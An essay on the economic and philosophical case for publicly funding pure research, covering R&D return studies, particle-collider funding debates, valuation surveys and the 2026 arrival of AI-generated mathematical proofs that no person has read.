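In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to count the contributions of research to weapons instead of relying on anecdotes. In Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers compared twenty weapons systems, including the Polaris missile, with their predecessors and traced the improvements back to 710 research "events". About 91% of these were advances in technology and 9% in science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from science with no practical aim.

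The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds pure research, paid for a study called TRACES. It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back about fifty years. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), about 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, or research without a practical goal.

The two studies disagree largely because they looked back over different periods. Hindsight counted only contributions made since the Second World War. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission research events happened at least twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A study that looks back only twenty years will therefore miss most of the pure research.

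Both agencies had budgets at stake. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the military's results in advance. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that the political row over the Defense Department's first preview in 1966 may have influenced what the department put in its later reports. Both studies also started from finished products that worked, so they can show where successful products came from but not what share of pure research leads to such products.

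Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones came closer to answering that in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), because they started from research as well as from inventions. They linked 4.8 million US patents with 32 million scientific papers through chains of citations, in which a patent cites a paper, that paper cites an earlier one, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected forward to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. The typical distance was two to four steps, and mathematics papers tended to be the furthest from patents.

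These figures make it hard to argue that most science is unconnected to technology. But a chain of four citations is weak evidence that an invention depended on the paper at the far end, since scientists cite work for many reasons, including courtesy. The 80% figure also excludes papers that nobody cited.

### What an extra grant produces

Economists need something like an experiment to learn what research causes, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of research, unintentionally comes close to providing one. Panels of scientists score proposals, and each institute pays for the best-ranked ones until its money runs out. One of two equally good proposals may therefore be funded, and the other rejected, because it went to an institute with more money that year. In *Taking Stock*, a review of research on the NIH, Sampat describes a 2019 study in which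 he, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used these funding differences to estimate the effect of NIH money on patenting. They found that an extra 10 million dollars led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. About half of the effect came from patents on diseases outside the funding institute's main area, which supports Bush's claim that useful results often turn up where nobody planned them.

A patent is still far from a cure, and many benefits of medical research never appear in a patent. Sampat adds that researchers need to do more to check whether citations measure influence. The study also provides little evidence on whether research driven by curiosity alone would have done as well, because the NIH exists to improve health and most of its institutes are named after diseases.

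In 2025 the same two economists, with Danielle Li and Matthew Clancy, asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used the panels' scores for grants awarded from 1980 to 2007 to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of the spending. Slightly more than half of the new drugs they examined had a patent that cited at least one paper from those grants.

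The effect looks smaller on a stricter test, since only about 12% of the drugs had at least a quarter of their cited papers depend on grants at risk. Some of that work would have found another funder. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cuts to NIH, FDA could slash drug approvals* (2025) reports a forecast for members of Congress that gives a much smaller effect, though for a smaller cut. It predicts that cutting NIH funding by 10% would eventually mean about 4.5% fewer new drugs, or roughly two a year, with the full effect taking thirty years.

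### Returns across the whole economy

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the return on research in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022) by asking what a country would lose if it stopped all research and development for one year. Suppose it spends 2.7% of its income on research, and research raises its income by 1.8% a year. For every $100 of income, stopping for a year saves $2.70 but leaves income $1.80 lower in every later year than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth $1.80 ÷ 0.05 = $36 today. Each dollar of research therefore brings 36 ÷ 2.7, or about $13, in benefits. If the growth takes ten years to arrive, the figure falls to about $8.

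Jones and Summers found it difficult to get an estimate below 4 dollars of benefit per dollar spent on research, even on very cautious assumptions, and reached more than 20 when they included benefits such as better health. Their method counts the cost of failed research, so it avoids the bias of looking only at successes. However, it assumes that research produces most or all of the growth in productivity. Their figure for research spending, 2.7% of GDP, also includes companies' product development, so the result is an average for all research, of which pure research is a small part.

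Fieldhouse and Mertens give the most detailed recent estimate for government research in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025). They examined Congress's postwar budgets for five agencies and separated changes made in response to the economy from changes with other causes. They then tracked productivity for up to fifteen years after each change that was not a response to the economy. When the stock of government research capital rose by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, and the effect became clear only after eight to fifteen years. Part of the rise came from new roads, schools and other public works that accompanied the research money. After removing that part, they estimated that 1% more government research capital raises business output by 0.11%.

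That figure roughly reproduces the rate of return in *The Returns to Government R&D*. Government research capital averaged 6.6% of the economy's annual output, so an extra dollar of it raised output by about 0.11 ÷ 0.066, or 1.67 dollars a year, a return of 167%. The paper estimates returns of 140% to 210% a year for civilian research, and an earlier version gave 150% to 300%. It found no reliable effect for defence research, perhaps because secrecy limits spillovers or because the benefits take more than fifteen years to appear.

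Even the lower figure is far above the return on ordinary investments. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, warn that past American budget cuts mostly spared civilian research, so cuts that did not could do more harm to growth. But most of the extra dollars in their data went to NASA, whose moon landings were a planned goal, and the NIH came next. The estimate therefore supports government research much more than it supports research without a planned use, though the increases did raise spending on basic research by relatively more. Fieldhouse and Mertens also caution that their figures are averages from 1948 to 2021 and that future returns may differ.

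### Should the next dollar be directed?

A funder who accepts all this evidence still has to decide whether to spend the next dollar on a researcher's own question or on a problem that the funder sets. High average returns do not settle this, because the best projects usually get money first and the next one may be much worse. Sampat reports that by 1963 Bush himself was telling Congress that with enough money the country would inevitably support trivial work.

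The limited evidence comes mostly from medicine and is mixed. Li, Azoulay and Sampat found in 2017 that 31% of NIH grants led to papers that a private patent later cited, but grants for more basic work did no better or worse on this measure than more applied ones. In an earlier study, Michael Toole found that public money for basic research stimulated drug companies' own research more than public money for clinical research did. Kyle Myers found that grants on topics chosen by the NIH produced more than grants on topics chosen by the scientists, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for who the scientists were and their fields.

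Azoulay and two colleagues compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similar scientists on NIH grants. The charity funds people rather than projects, supports them for longer, and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced more novel and more highly cited papers, but also more failures. Bush and Polanyi would have predicted this, but the charity also chooses its scientists carefully and gives them detailed feedback, so freedom may not be the cause.

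No study has randomly assigned money to directed and undirected research and then followed both for decades, as TRACES suggests would be necessary. Patents are also a biased measure for this purpose, since they favour research close to a product. On present evidence, a government that wants practical benefits has good reason to fund some research without a planned use, but it has no good estimate of how much to fund.

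### Kealey's case against public funding

The British biochemist Terence Kealey thinks governments should spend almost nothing on scientific research. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), he argued that Britain led the Industrial Revolution with little state support for science, while France supported its scientists generously and lagged behind. The United States overtook Britain before the US government funded much research. He thinks public funding mainly replaces private funding. He also relies on a 2003 OECD study, which found that business research was associated with faster growth in rich countries and publicly performed research was not.

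Kealey also disputes the premise that knowledge is free once it is published. He argues that a firm needs its own scientists to understand and copy what others discover, and that the best way to keep them is to let them do research. In 2014 he and the economist Martin Ricketts described science as a "contribution good", which mainly benefits those who contribute to it. If this is right, firms have a reason to do pure research even though they cannot charge for the results. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who do not oppose public funding, had similarly argued in 1989 that a firm's research also improves its ability to learn from others.

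A brief from the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, adds that war led governments to fund science, and that Bush wrote his report because he feared peace would break up his corps of government-funded scientists. He may well have feared that, but his motive is irrelevant to whether industry neglects pure research.

Bush's answer to this history was that American mechanics in the nineteenth century had built largely on the discoveries of European scientists. A country can grow rich without paying for pure science as long as others do, as one would expect if knowledge spills over. The American government had also been supporting research in agricultural colleges for decades, which Bush thought had brought great benefits.

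The newer evidence goes against Kealey's view that public money displaces private money. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that companies spent slightly more on research after civilian research budgets rose. Toole and Azoulay's group also found that NIH money encourages private work, though Sampat thinks stronger evidence is needed. The OECD's result is easier to explain if much government research is military and the rest takes eight years or more to affect productivity.

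Kealey is right that firms pay for pure research. Since the war, American private spending on basic research has averaged 0.14% of national income, compared with 0.23% from the government. Nelson used the fact that firms pay for such research to argue against the conclusion Kealey draws from it. A firm collects only part of the benefit of its pure research. If it still finds a project worth funding, the project must be worth considerably more to society than it costs, and so must others that the firm narrowly rejects. Nelson conceded that this proof was not airtight, because company research and university research differ.

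### When AI companies do the research

AI companies now pay for pure research and publish some of it, as OpenAI did with the theorem about four-dimensional spheres. Nobody will buy that theorem, so Arrow's reasoning about prices applies to it in full. But a company can profit from it indirectly, because a famous proof advertises a model that the company sells. This benefit depends on how impressive the problem is, so companies have a reason to work on famous conjectures and much less reason to do useful but unglamorous work such as checking other people's results.

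Risk matters less than it did in 1962, because a company that can set AI agents to work on thousands of problems at once can insure itself against failures much better than DuPont could. It may also have more uses for what it finds. Arrow thought that the discoverer of a fact often could not exploit it as well as others could, but a company whose systems work in every field is the extreme case of Nelson's firm with many products. This gives it a stronger reason both to do pure research and to keep the results secret for use in its own next projects, so its competitors have to discover the same things again.

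Companies may also hold back a result or the means of getting it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the weaknesses in cryptography. They had a good reason in that case, but outsiders cannot easily tell caution from commercial secrecy. Nelson preferred universities for basic research partly because they are more likely to publish their findings in full.

Falling costs change which worthwhile projects need public money, and may increase their number. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of the free pure project in the table from 10 million dollars to 3 million. The firm expects to keep 4 million, so it will now fund the project itself, and a public grant would only replace the firm's money, as Kealey fears. But another project, with an expected benefit to society of 8 million, was not worth doing at a cost of 10 million. At 3 million it would bring society a net gain of 5 million, but the firm will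 still refuse it because it would keep only 1.6 million of the benefit.

Universities also train scientists, which the companies do not. Bush thought the real limit on new knowledge was the number of trained scientists, and he wanted public money to pay for training as well as discovery. Arrow called the way teaching and research support each other "something of a lucky accident". Students learn to do research by working on unsolved problems, and an AI system that solves those problems first, at a lower price, trains no students. A country that left pure research to AI companies would have to find another way to train people who can understand, check and use the results.

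## Public money for knowledge nobody expects to use

In April 1969 the physicist Robert Wilson asked a committee of the US Congress for money to build a particle accelerator near Chicago, at the laboratory now known as Fermilab. According to the American Physical Society, some members of Congress doubted that they should pay so much for a machine with no obvious benefit to the nation. Perricone's *Some Words of Wilson* reprints an exchange between Wilson and Senator John Pastore. Pastore asked whether the accelerator had anything to do with the country's security, and Wilson said it did not. Pastore then asked whether it would help in the race with the Russians. Wilson said it might in the long run, through new technology. Otherwise, he said, the question was "Are we good painters, good sculptors, great poets?" He said the new knowledge would do nothing directly to defend the country "except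 to make it worth defending."

Wilson claimed that knowledge is part of what makes a country good, much as mathematics is part of Steininger and Yurkevich's friendship. The claim justifies spending something on physics, but it justifies spending on poetry equally well, and a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on either. Congress authorised about $250 million for the accelerator, while the National Endowment for the Arts received about $8 million that year. Few members can have thought that the accelerator's cultural value alone was worth thirty years of the national arts budget. Other considerations, such as the prestige physicists had won in the war, probably counted for more than Wilson's eloquence.

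### Weinberg's criteria

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, addressed the question of priorities in a 1963 essay for the journal *Minerva*. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, a version for physicists, Weinberg (1964) warned that scientists would eventually want more resources than society could spare, so governments would have to choose between fields with little in common, such as high-energy physics and oceanography.

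Weinberg's "internal" criteria are whether a field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are competent. A field can meet both and still be a poor use of public money, so he added the "external" criteria of technological, social and scientific merit. A field has technological merit if it serves a worthwhile practical end, and social merit if it contributes to welfare or to something else society values, such as cooperation between nations. Scientific merit matters most for pure research. Other things being equal, Weinberg gave the highest rating to the field that "illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines". In *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, Bromley (2003), a former science adviser to President George H. W. Bush, credited Weinberg with pioneering the kind of analysis that funding panels need.

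High-energy physics, which uses accelerators to study the smallest constituents of matter, did badly on these criteria. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters*, from June 1964, Victor Weisskopf accepted the criteria but disputed the result. Weisskopf was then head of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He argued that protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter, so their structure cannot be remote from the rest of science. He admitted that most chemists and physicists can treat an atomic nucleus as a charged point and ignore what is inside it. But relativity is also irrelevant to most scientific work, and he thought its insight into space and time would have justified even more money than high-energy physics was getting.

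Weinberg replied that relativity had been "a cheap discovery", and that he did not object to cheap ones. He thought quantum mechanics was a better comparison. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, whereas hardly any field in 1964 was waiting for results from accelerators. As a physicist he would have loved to know where the elementary electric charge comes from, but he would have been at least as satisfied to learn which protein stores memories in the brain.

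Hurka's two kinds of generality help to explain this disagreement. Weisskopf prized truths that apply to all matter, which have great intrinsic generality, while Weinberg prized truths that scientists use to explain many others, which have great relative generality. According to Joseph Moore, Hurka suggested in his second lecture that relative generality may add more value, and this favours Weinberg. But relative generality can grow as scientists find new uses for a theory, and nobody in 1964 could know how much accelerator results would later explain. Weisskopf already suspected that they would help to explain the violent events that astronomers had just discovered at the centres of galaxies.

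### The Superconducting Super Collider

The argument returned in the 1980s, when American physicists proposed the Superconducting Super Collider. It would have been an 83-kilometre ring under Texas, colliding particles at about three times the energy CERN reaches today (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*).

The collider's best-known scientific opponent was Philip Anderson, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on solids. In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, he argued that we cannot work out how large collections of particles behave from the laws governing single ones, so each level of complexity needs fundamental research of its own. He told Congress that the results of particle physics were no more fundamental than Alan Turing's founding of computer science or the discovery of the structure of DNA. In effect, he applied Alvin Weinberg's criterion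 of scientific merit, arguing that finding new particles would do little to explain what other scientists study and that the collider would compete with those scientists for money.

The particle theorist Steven Weinberg, who was not related to Alvin, defended the project in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). He argued that someone who keeps asking why chalk is white, or why the sun shines, will eventually be asking about elementary particles and forces. He thought this made particle physics more fundamental than other fields, although its discoveries might not help a chemist at work.

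Neither man doubted that knowledge is good in itself. Steven Weinberg was probably right that explanations converge on particle physics, but it does not follow that the next discovery there is worth thousands of smaller ones elsewhere. Hurka would also reject that inference, since he thinks each extension of a truth's scope adds less value than the one before.

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had begun. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016) attributes the decision to the rise in the estimated cost from $4.4 billion to $12 billion. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what members of Congress thought the knowledge was worth.

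Canelli thinks the United States would probably have discovered the Higgs boson, the particle that confirmed how other particles get their mass, years before CERN did in 2012. Someone who cares only about the knowledge would see this delay as a modest loss, because Americans now know about the Higgs boson as well as Europeans do. The greater loss is any discovery that could have been made only at the higher energies. Wilson would have counted a further loss, because he also cared about what his country achieved.

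European governments now face a similar choice. In May 2026 CERN's council unanimously backed the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre successor to its present machine. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) reported that the scientific case was settled but the funding was not. In October WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about €16 billion and predicted difficult negotiations.

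### Taxing people who do not share the interest

Even if knowing about the Higgs boson is good in itself, a taxpayer who has no interest in it can still ask why the state should make her pay for the research.

The American philosopher John Rawls took her side in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, their talents or their values. He thought they would refuse to let the state promote excellence in science and art for its own sake, because any of them might turn out to care about something else and have to pay for other people's ideals. He concluded that a just state may not subsidise universities or opera simply because they are valuable in themselves, at significant expense to people who get no compensating benefit.

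Rawls did allow public money for research on other grounds. One is that the research serves the long-term interests of the worst-off, which is where the economic argument about spillovers applies. Another is that citizens agree to pay for it. Rawls imagined a special branch of government through which citizens could buy public goods together. Under its rule, which he borrowed from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, no project goes ahead unless citizens also agree, unanimously or nearly so, on how to share its cost.

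Suppose a telescope costs 100 and a society has ten members. Five would each pay up to 30 for it, and the other five would pay nothing. The total benefit is 150, so the telescope is worth building. An equal tax of 10 would leave the first five better off by 20 each and the other five worse off by 10 each, so the other five would vote against it. If the five enthusiasts paid 20 each instead, they would still gain 10 each and nobody would lose. But an enthusiast who pretended to be indifferent would pay nothing and still get the discoveries.

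In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls was more permissive. He listed public funding for museums and the arts among the questions that do not affect the basic terms of justice, and he let citizens vote on these according to their own values. Funding for a collider seems to belong in the same category. On this later view, a majority may pay for knowledge because it thinks knowledge is good in itself, provided it has first secured everyone's basic rights and needs.

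Perfectionists go further and hold that the state may, or should, promote what is really good in human lives. Hurka defended this position in his third Uehiro Lecture, on 8 March 2024. According to Joseph Moore, he dismissed the popular arguments for a neutral state and tried to show that perfectionism has attractive results. He defended only non-coercive measures such as subsidies, which would let the state fund physics without forcing anyone to study it.

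A taxpayer with no interest in pure research will object that taxes are compulsory. A perfectionist can reply that all public spending relies on compulsory taxes, and that nobody asks whether each taxpayer wants a new court or lighthouse. This reply only partly succeeds. A court protects even people who dislike it, but Hurka places the value of knowledge in the minds that have it, so a taxpayer who never learns anything about the Higgs boson gets none of that value. The perfectionist has to say that it is fair to make this taxpayer pay for a good that other people enjoy. Many people accept this for museums and national parks when the sums are small, but few would if the money came out of somebody's rent.

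Hurka's version also gives a government reasons to hesitate over expensive physics. He wants the state to promote the total value of everyone's knowledge and achievements, so a large number of modest pieces of knowledge spread across a population may be worth more than a few great ones. He also thinks that people need material security before they can achieve much. CERN has about 11,000 visiting scientists. If its Large Hadron Collider, which cost €13.5 billion, had given understanding only to them, the cost would have been more than €1.2 million each, and the same money spent on schools might have produced far more knowledge. A defender of the collider can answer that schools can teach only what somebody has discovered, and that children will be learning about the Higgs boson for generations.

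### Putting a price on the Large Hadron Collider

Economists have tried to put a monetary value on knowledge nobody expects to use, so that they can count it with a project's other benefits. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, compared the collider's costs with its benefits from 1993 to 2025. They assumed that later uses of its discoveries would be worth nothing, because nobody can predict them. They then added "existence value", an idea from environmental economics. People may be willing to pay for discoveries they will never use, just as they may be willing to pay to preserve a wilderness they will never visit.

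| Benefit | € billion | Share of total | How the economists valued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of students and young researchers | 5.5 | 33% | Extra pay over their careers |
| Technology | 5.4 | 33% | Suppliers' extra profits, and savings from free software |
| Existence value | 3.2 | 20% | A survey of students |
| Visits, news and websites | 2.1 | 13% | Travel costs and the time people spent |
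| Scientific papers | 0.3 | 2% | The time scientists spent on them |
| All benefits | 16.4 | | |
| Cost | 13.5 | | |

Florio and colleagues concluded that the collider was worth €2.9 billion more than it cost, with about a 90% chance that its benefits exceeded its costs. Without existence value, which they estimated from a survey, the benefits come to €13.2 billion, slightly less than the cost, so the conclusion depends on the survey.

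Interviewers gave 1,027 students in Milan, Paris, Exeter and A Coruña a one-page summary of the collider's Wikipedia entry. They then asked each student to choose between paying nothing, 50 cents, €1 or €2 a year for thirty years, and 73% chose to pay something. Florio and colleagues assumed that the same share of all graduates in CERN's member countries would pay, that nobody without a degree would, and that people elsewhere would add another 21%. Their assumptions imply an average of about €1.37 a year, or €41 over thirty years, from roughly 78 million people.

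Florio and colleagues were cautious in assuming that people without degrees would pay nothing, but less cautious in other choices. They did not discount the thirty years of payments, although they discounted the other benefits and the costs. Discounting the payments at 3% a year would make them worth about a third less. The amounts students could choose from also came from a remark by Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who later became CERN's director-general, that CERN costs each taxpayer a cup of coffee a year. A student who sees that the choices stop at €2 may well take €1 to be a reasonable answer.

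The same survey also asked about a single payment of €30. Catalano and colleagues estimated from the answers that students would pay €7.70 on average, once. If every graduate in the population that Florio and colleagues used paid that amount, the existence value would be about €0.8 billion, and the collider's surplus would shrink from €2.9 billion to about €0.5 billion. The same people therefore valued the same discoveries very differently depending on the form of the question.

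Herwig Schopper, who ran CERN in the 1980s, questioned other parts of the calculation in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015). He pointed out that the collider exists mainly to increase scientific knowledge, but that scientific papers account for less than 2% of the benefits. The economists valued a paper by the time its authors spent on it, at their normal pay. On this method, a discovery that took twice as long would be worth twice as much. Schopper also noted that the economists charged the collider with only 10% of CERN's general costs. Charging 75% would add several billion euros, enough to wipe out the surplus.

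Two-thirds of the benefits come from training and technology, and another large engineering project might have provided much of both. Even if the figures are right, they show only that building the collider was better than not building it, not that it was the best use of €13.5 billion. Florio and colleagues themselves say that governments should not base funding decisions on such figures alone.

### What taxpayers say they would pay

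A later survey dealt with the most obvious weakness, the use of students. Florio and Giffoni (2020), in *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN*, had a polling company question a representative sample of 1,005 French adults. Respondents saw a two-page description of CERN and a short film, then chose between a future with new accelerators, which would raise their taxes by a stated amount, and one without. Depending on their answer, the pollsters proposed a higher or lower amount, and finally asked for the most they would pay.

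After Florio and Giffoni removed 29 people who objected to public funding or international organisations as such, and 12 whose offers were implausibly high for their incomes, 48.5% of the rest would pay nothing. The average depends on how one treats these zeros. A standard model gives €3.97 a year, a model that allows for a large group at zero gives €16.93, and a simple average of the stated maximums gives €13.47. French adults were already paying about €2.70 a year for CERN through their taxes. Florio and Giffoni conclude that, on any of these estimates, people would pay more than they do now. The lowest estimate supports this only weakly, because its margin of error runs from €0.74 to €7.20, which includes the current €2.70.

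These answers bear on Rawls's first view, since a tax that 48.5% of the public would refuse falls far short of unanimous support. If only the willing paid, each would owe about €5.24 a year instead of €2.70. Their average stated maximum was about €26, so in principle they could pay for CERN on their own and still be better off. But nobody's tax depended on the answers. If it had, many of the willing would have had a reason to say they would refuse too.

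Respondents had also just read that CERN's technology has uses in medicine, archaeology and national security. Before that, 93% had agreed that improving health and quality of life was an important reason for research, and 81% had said the same of learning about the universe. Some were probably offering money in the hope of cures. Florio and colleagues had already admitted that answers to such surveys may mix existence value with hopes of later use.

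Another survey asked people what they would pay for the Future Circular Collider. The answers varied by country, but *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) gives a total of 570 billion Swiss francs for the first stage, compared with 28.6 billion for all the benefits that economists can measure more directly. The paper presents this as one of the strongest economic arguments for building the collider.

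Existence value was 20% of the benefits of the present collider, and on these figures it would be 95% of the benefits of the next one. A finance minister should be suspicious of a change this large, because a small stated value per person, multiplied by hundreds of millions of people and many years, can justify almost any project.

### A price for value or for a preference

Catalano and colleagues define existence value by the pleasure people take in knowing that something may be discovered. Like final value, it sets usefulness aside, but it depends on what people want, and they could be wrong in what they want, as misers are about money. If nobody cared about the Higgs boson, its existence value would be zero, though Hurka would still think the particle worth knowing about.

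The amounts people offer in these surveys also depend on things, such as their income, that cannot affect how much a truth is worth knowing. In the French survey, people with higher incomes generally offered more, as did people who had already heard of CERN. Florio and Giffoni infer from the CERN result that publicity for science creates social value. Hurka could agree if the publicity taught people some physics, but he would see no gain in knowledge if it only made them like CERN better.

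It is also unclear whether people are putting a price on the discoveries at all. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The respondents seem to have been offering money for a good cause, with little regard to how much good it did. Florio and Giffoni checked that people interested in science offer more, but did not test whether anyone would pay more for a machine likely to make more discoveries.

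On Rawls's view, willingness to pay is still the right thing to measure. He objected to funding excellence because it makes people pay for what they do not want, so a government needs to know what they want. The film and the two-page description even bring respondents slightly closer to the informed public that Kitcher imagined in his account of well-ordered science. But the answers are unreliable, and almost half of them are zero.

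A perfectionist can use the surveys only as evidence of what people believe is valuable. Measuring the value itself would require finding out how many people come to understand something because of a collider, and how well they understand it, which none of these surveys did.

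## Proofs that no person understands

At least some physicists understand what a particle collider finds, but AI systems now produce proofs in pure mathematics that nobody understands, including the people who ran the systems. This makes mathematics a good test of what is valuable about knowledge. Much of it has no expected use, and a computer can check a formal proof that no one has followed, so people can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why.

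This now happens with famous questions. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's list of open problems to count how many well-known ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none of them by AI. In 2026, thirteen had been solved by the end of November, all with AI's help.

### Two results of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For decades mathematicians tried to find out whether a flow that starts smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The text is 166 pages long, and 616,000 lines of Lean code certify it. When Gamburd wrote soon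 afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it.

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. According to Pagel, Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, and estimated that a version people could read would take more than 250,000 pages, which someone reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish.

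Mathematicians have used computers in proofs for half a century, but until now they have understood why the proofs worked. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their computer checked nearly two thousand arrangements, but they had devised the strategy themselves and could explain why those arrangements covered every map. Two years later Haken remarked that the computer could also print the whole formal proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Gamburd thinks that people can probably still read OpenAI's 166 pages. He predicted that proofs would soon appear that no person could understand in a lifetime, and the Riemann proof in its present form fits that description.

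Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, since computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion cases. The proof still added to what mathematicians know, even though nobody has followed it. They have spent a century proving theorems that assume the hypothesis, and the proof established the conclusions of all of them at once. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think this matters little, because such theorems are worth knowing whether or not the hypothesis is true. That holds for the ideas in the theorems' proofs, but a reader of one of these theorems used to learn only that two claims were linked, and now learns a fact about the primes.

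Pagel also expects the 17 million lines to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where or what they are.

### Thurston's printout and Rav's oracle

*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the American geometer William Thurston, gives the best-known account of what a proof lacks when no person understands it. Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour proof showed that people want to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compared such people to newcomers to computing who print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the list.

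Five years later the philosopher Yehuda Rav took the idea further with a thought experiment. Enayat (2026) recounts in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Rav imagined a machine called Pythiagora that could settle any mathematical question. Logicians had proved in the 1930s that no such machine is possible, but Rav asked what would happen if one existed. It would satisfy anyone who wanted only to know which statements are true. Rav thought mathematics would still be doomed, because people invent its methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

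If mathematicians would dread Pythiagora, they must want something besides its answers, but this might not be understanding. A different machine could answer every question with a proof so clear that any student could follow it. Mathematicians would then understand far more than they do now, but many would still be unhappy because they could no longer discover anything first. In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, A.T. (2026), an undergraduate, describes running in the rain to escape the news about Navier–Stokes, and later concluding that AI threatens achievement much more than the beauty of mathematics. Rav's story therefore mixes the loss of understanding with the loss of achievement, and only the loss of understanding bears on the value of knowledge.

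The Riemann proof also differs from an answer by Pythiagora because the Lean file contains every step of the argument, so someone could find any new methods in it. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit of information, verified or not verified, but this is true only of the checker's verdict.

### The declaration and its critics

Three days after OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited other mathematicians to sign, and more than 7,200 people did so within five days. The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They feared that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

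Some mathematicians had reached a similar view from their own work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that he counts as his second best. Once he had the right definitions, it was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist and inventing a language to express it. Other mathematicians adopted that language, and it ended up in a 700-page book. Bessis owes his reputation to a different result, the solution of a classical problem, but he thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he solved that problem.

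Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives a historical example. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained which equations can be solved in this way, by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Abel's original proof settled the question but is now nearly forgotten, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

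Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the problem-solvers and does not want to tell them their temperament is wrong, because he thinks both have been good for mathematics.

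Gowers is right that a problem can be an end for the person working on it. But someone who longs to solve a problem wants to solve it *herself*, and a machine's proof takes that chance away. An incomprehensible proof satisfies only people who just want to know the answer. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, calls the corresponding idea of progress the checklist model, in which mathematics advances by working through a list of major problems. By that standard, 2026 has been an extraordinarily good year. The alternative is the "generative encounter" model, in which progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes and experience.

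### Weatherall and Wolfson on correctness

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that a proof's correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for its epistemic value. They call a proof correct if somebody could write it out in a formal system, as Alpöge did in Lean. A proof has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do. They argue against the "Standard View" that an ordinary proof works because it corresponds to a formal one that somebody could in principle write.

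Weatherall and Wolfson offer two reasons why correctness is not enough. One is that the theorem has to be interesting, meaning that mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals. A system could generate correct theorems forever about structures with no connection to the rest of mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson recall the joke that every number is interesting, because the smallest uninteresting number would be interesting for that reason. Someone might likewise say that every correct proof has some feature of interest. They reply that mathematicians, whatever they are trying to do, are not trying to generate permitted strings of symbols.

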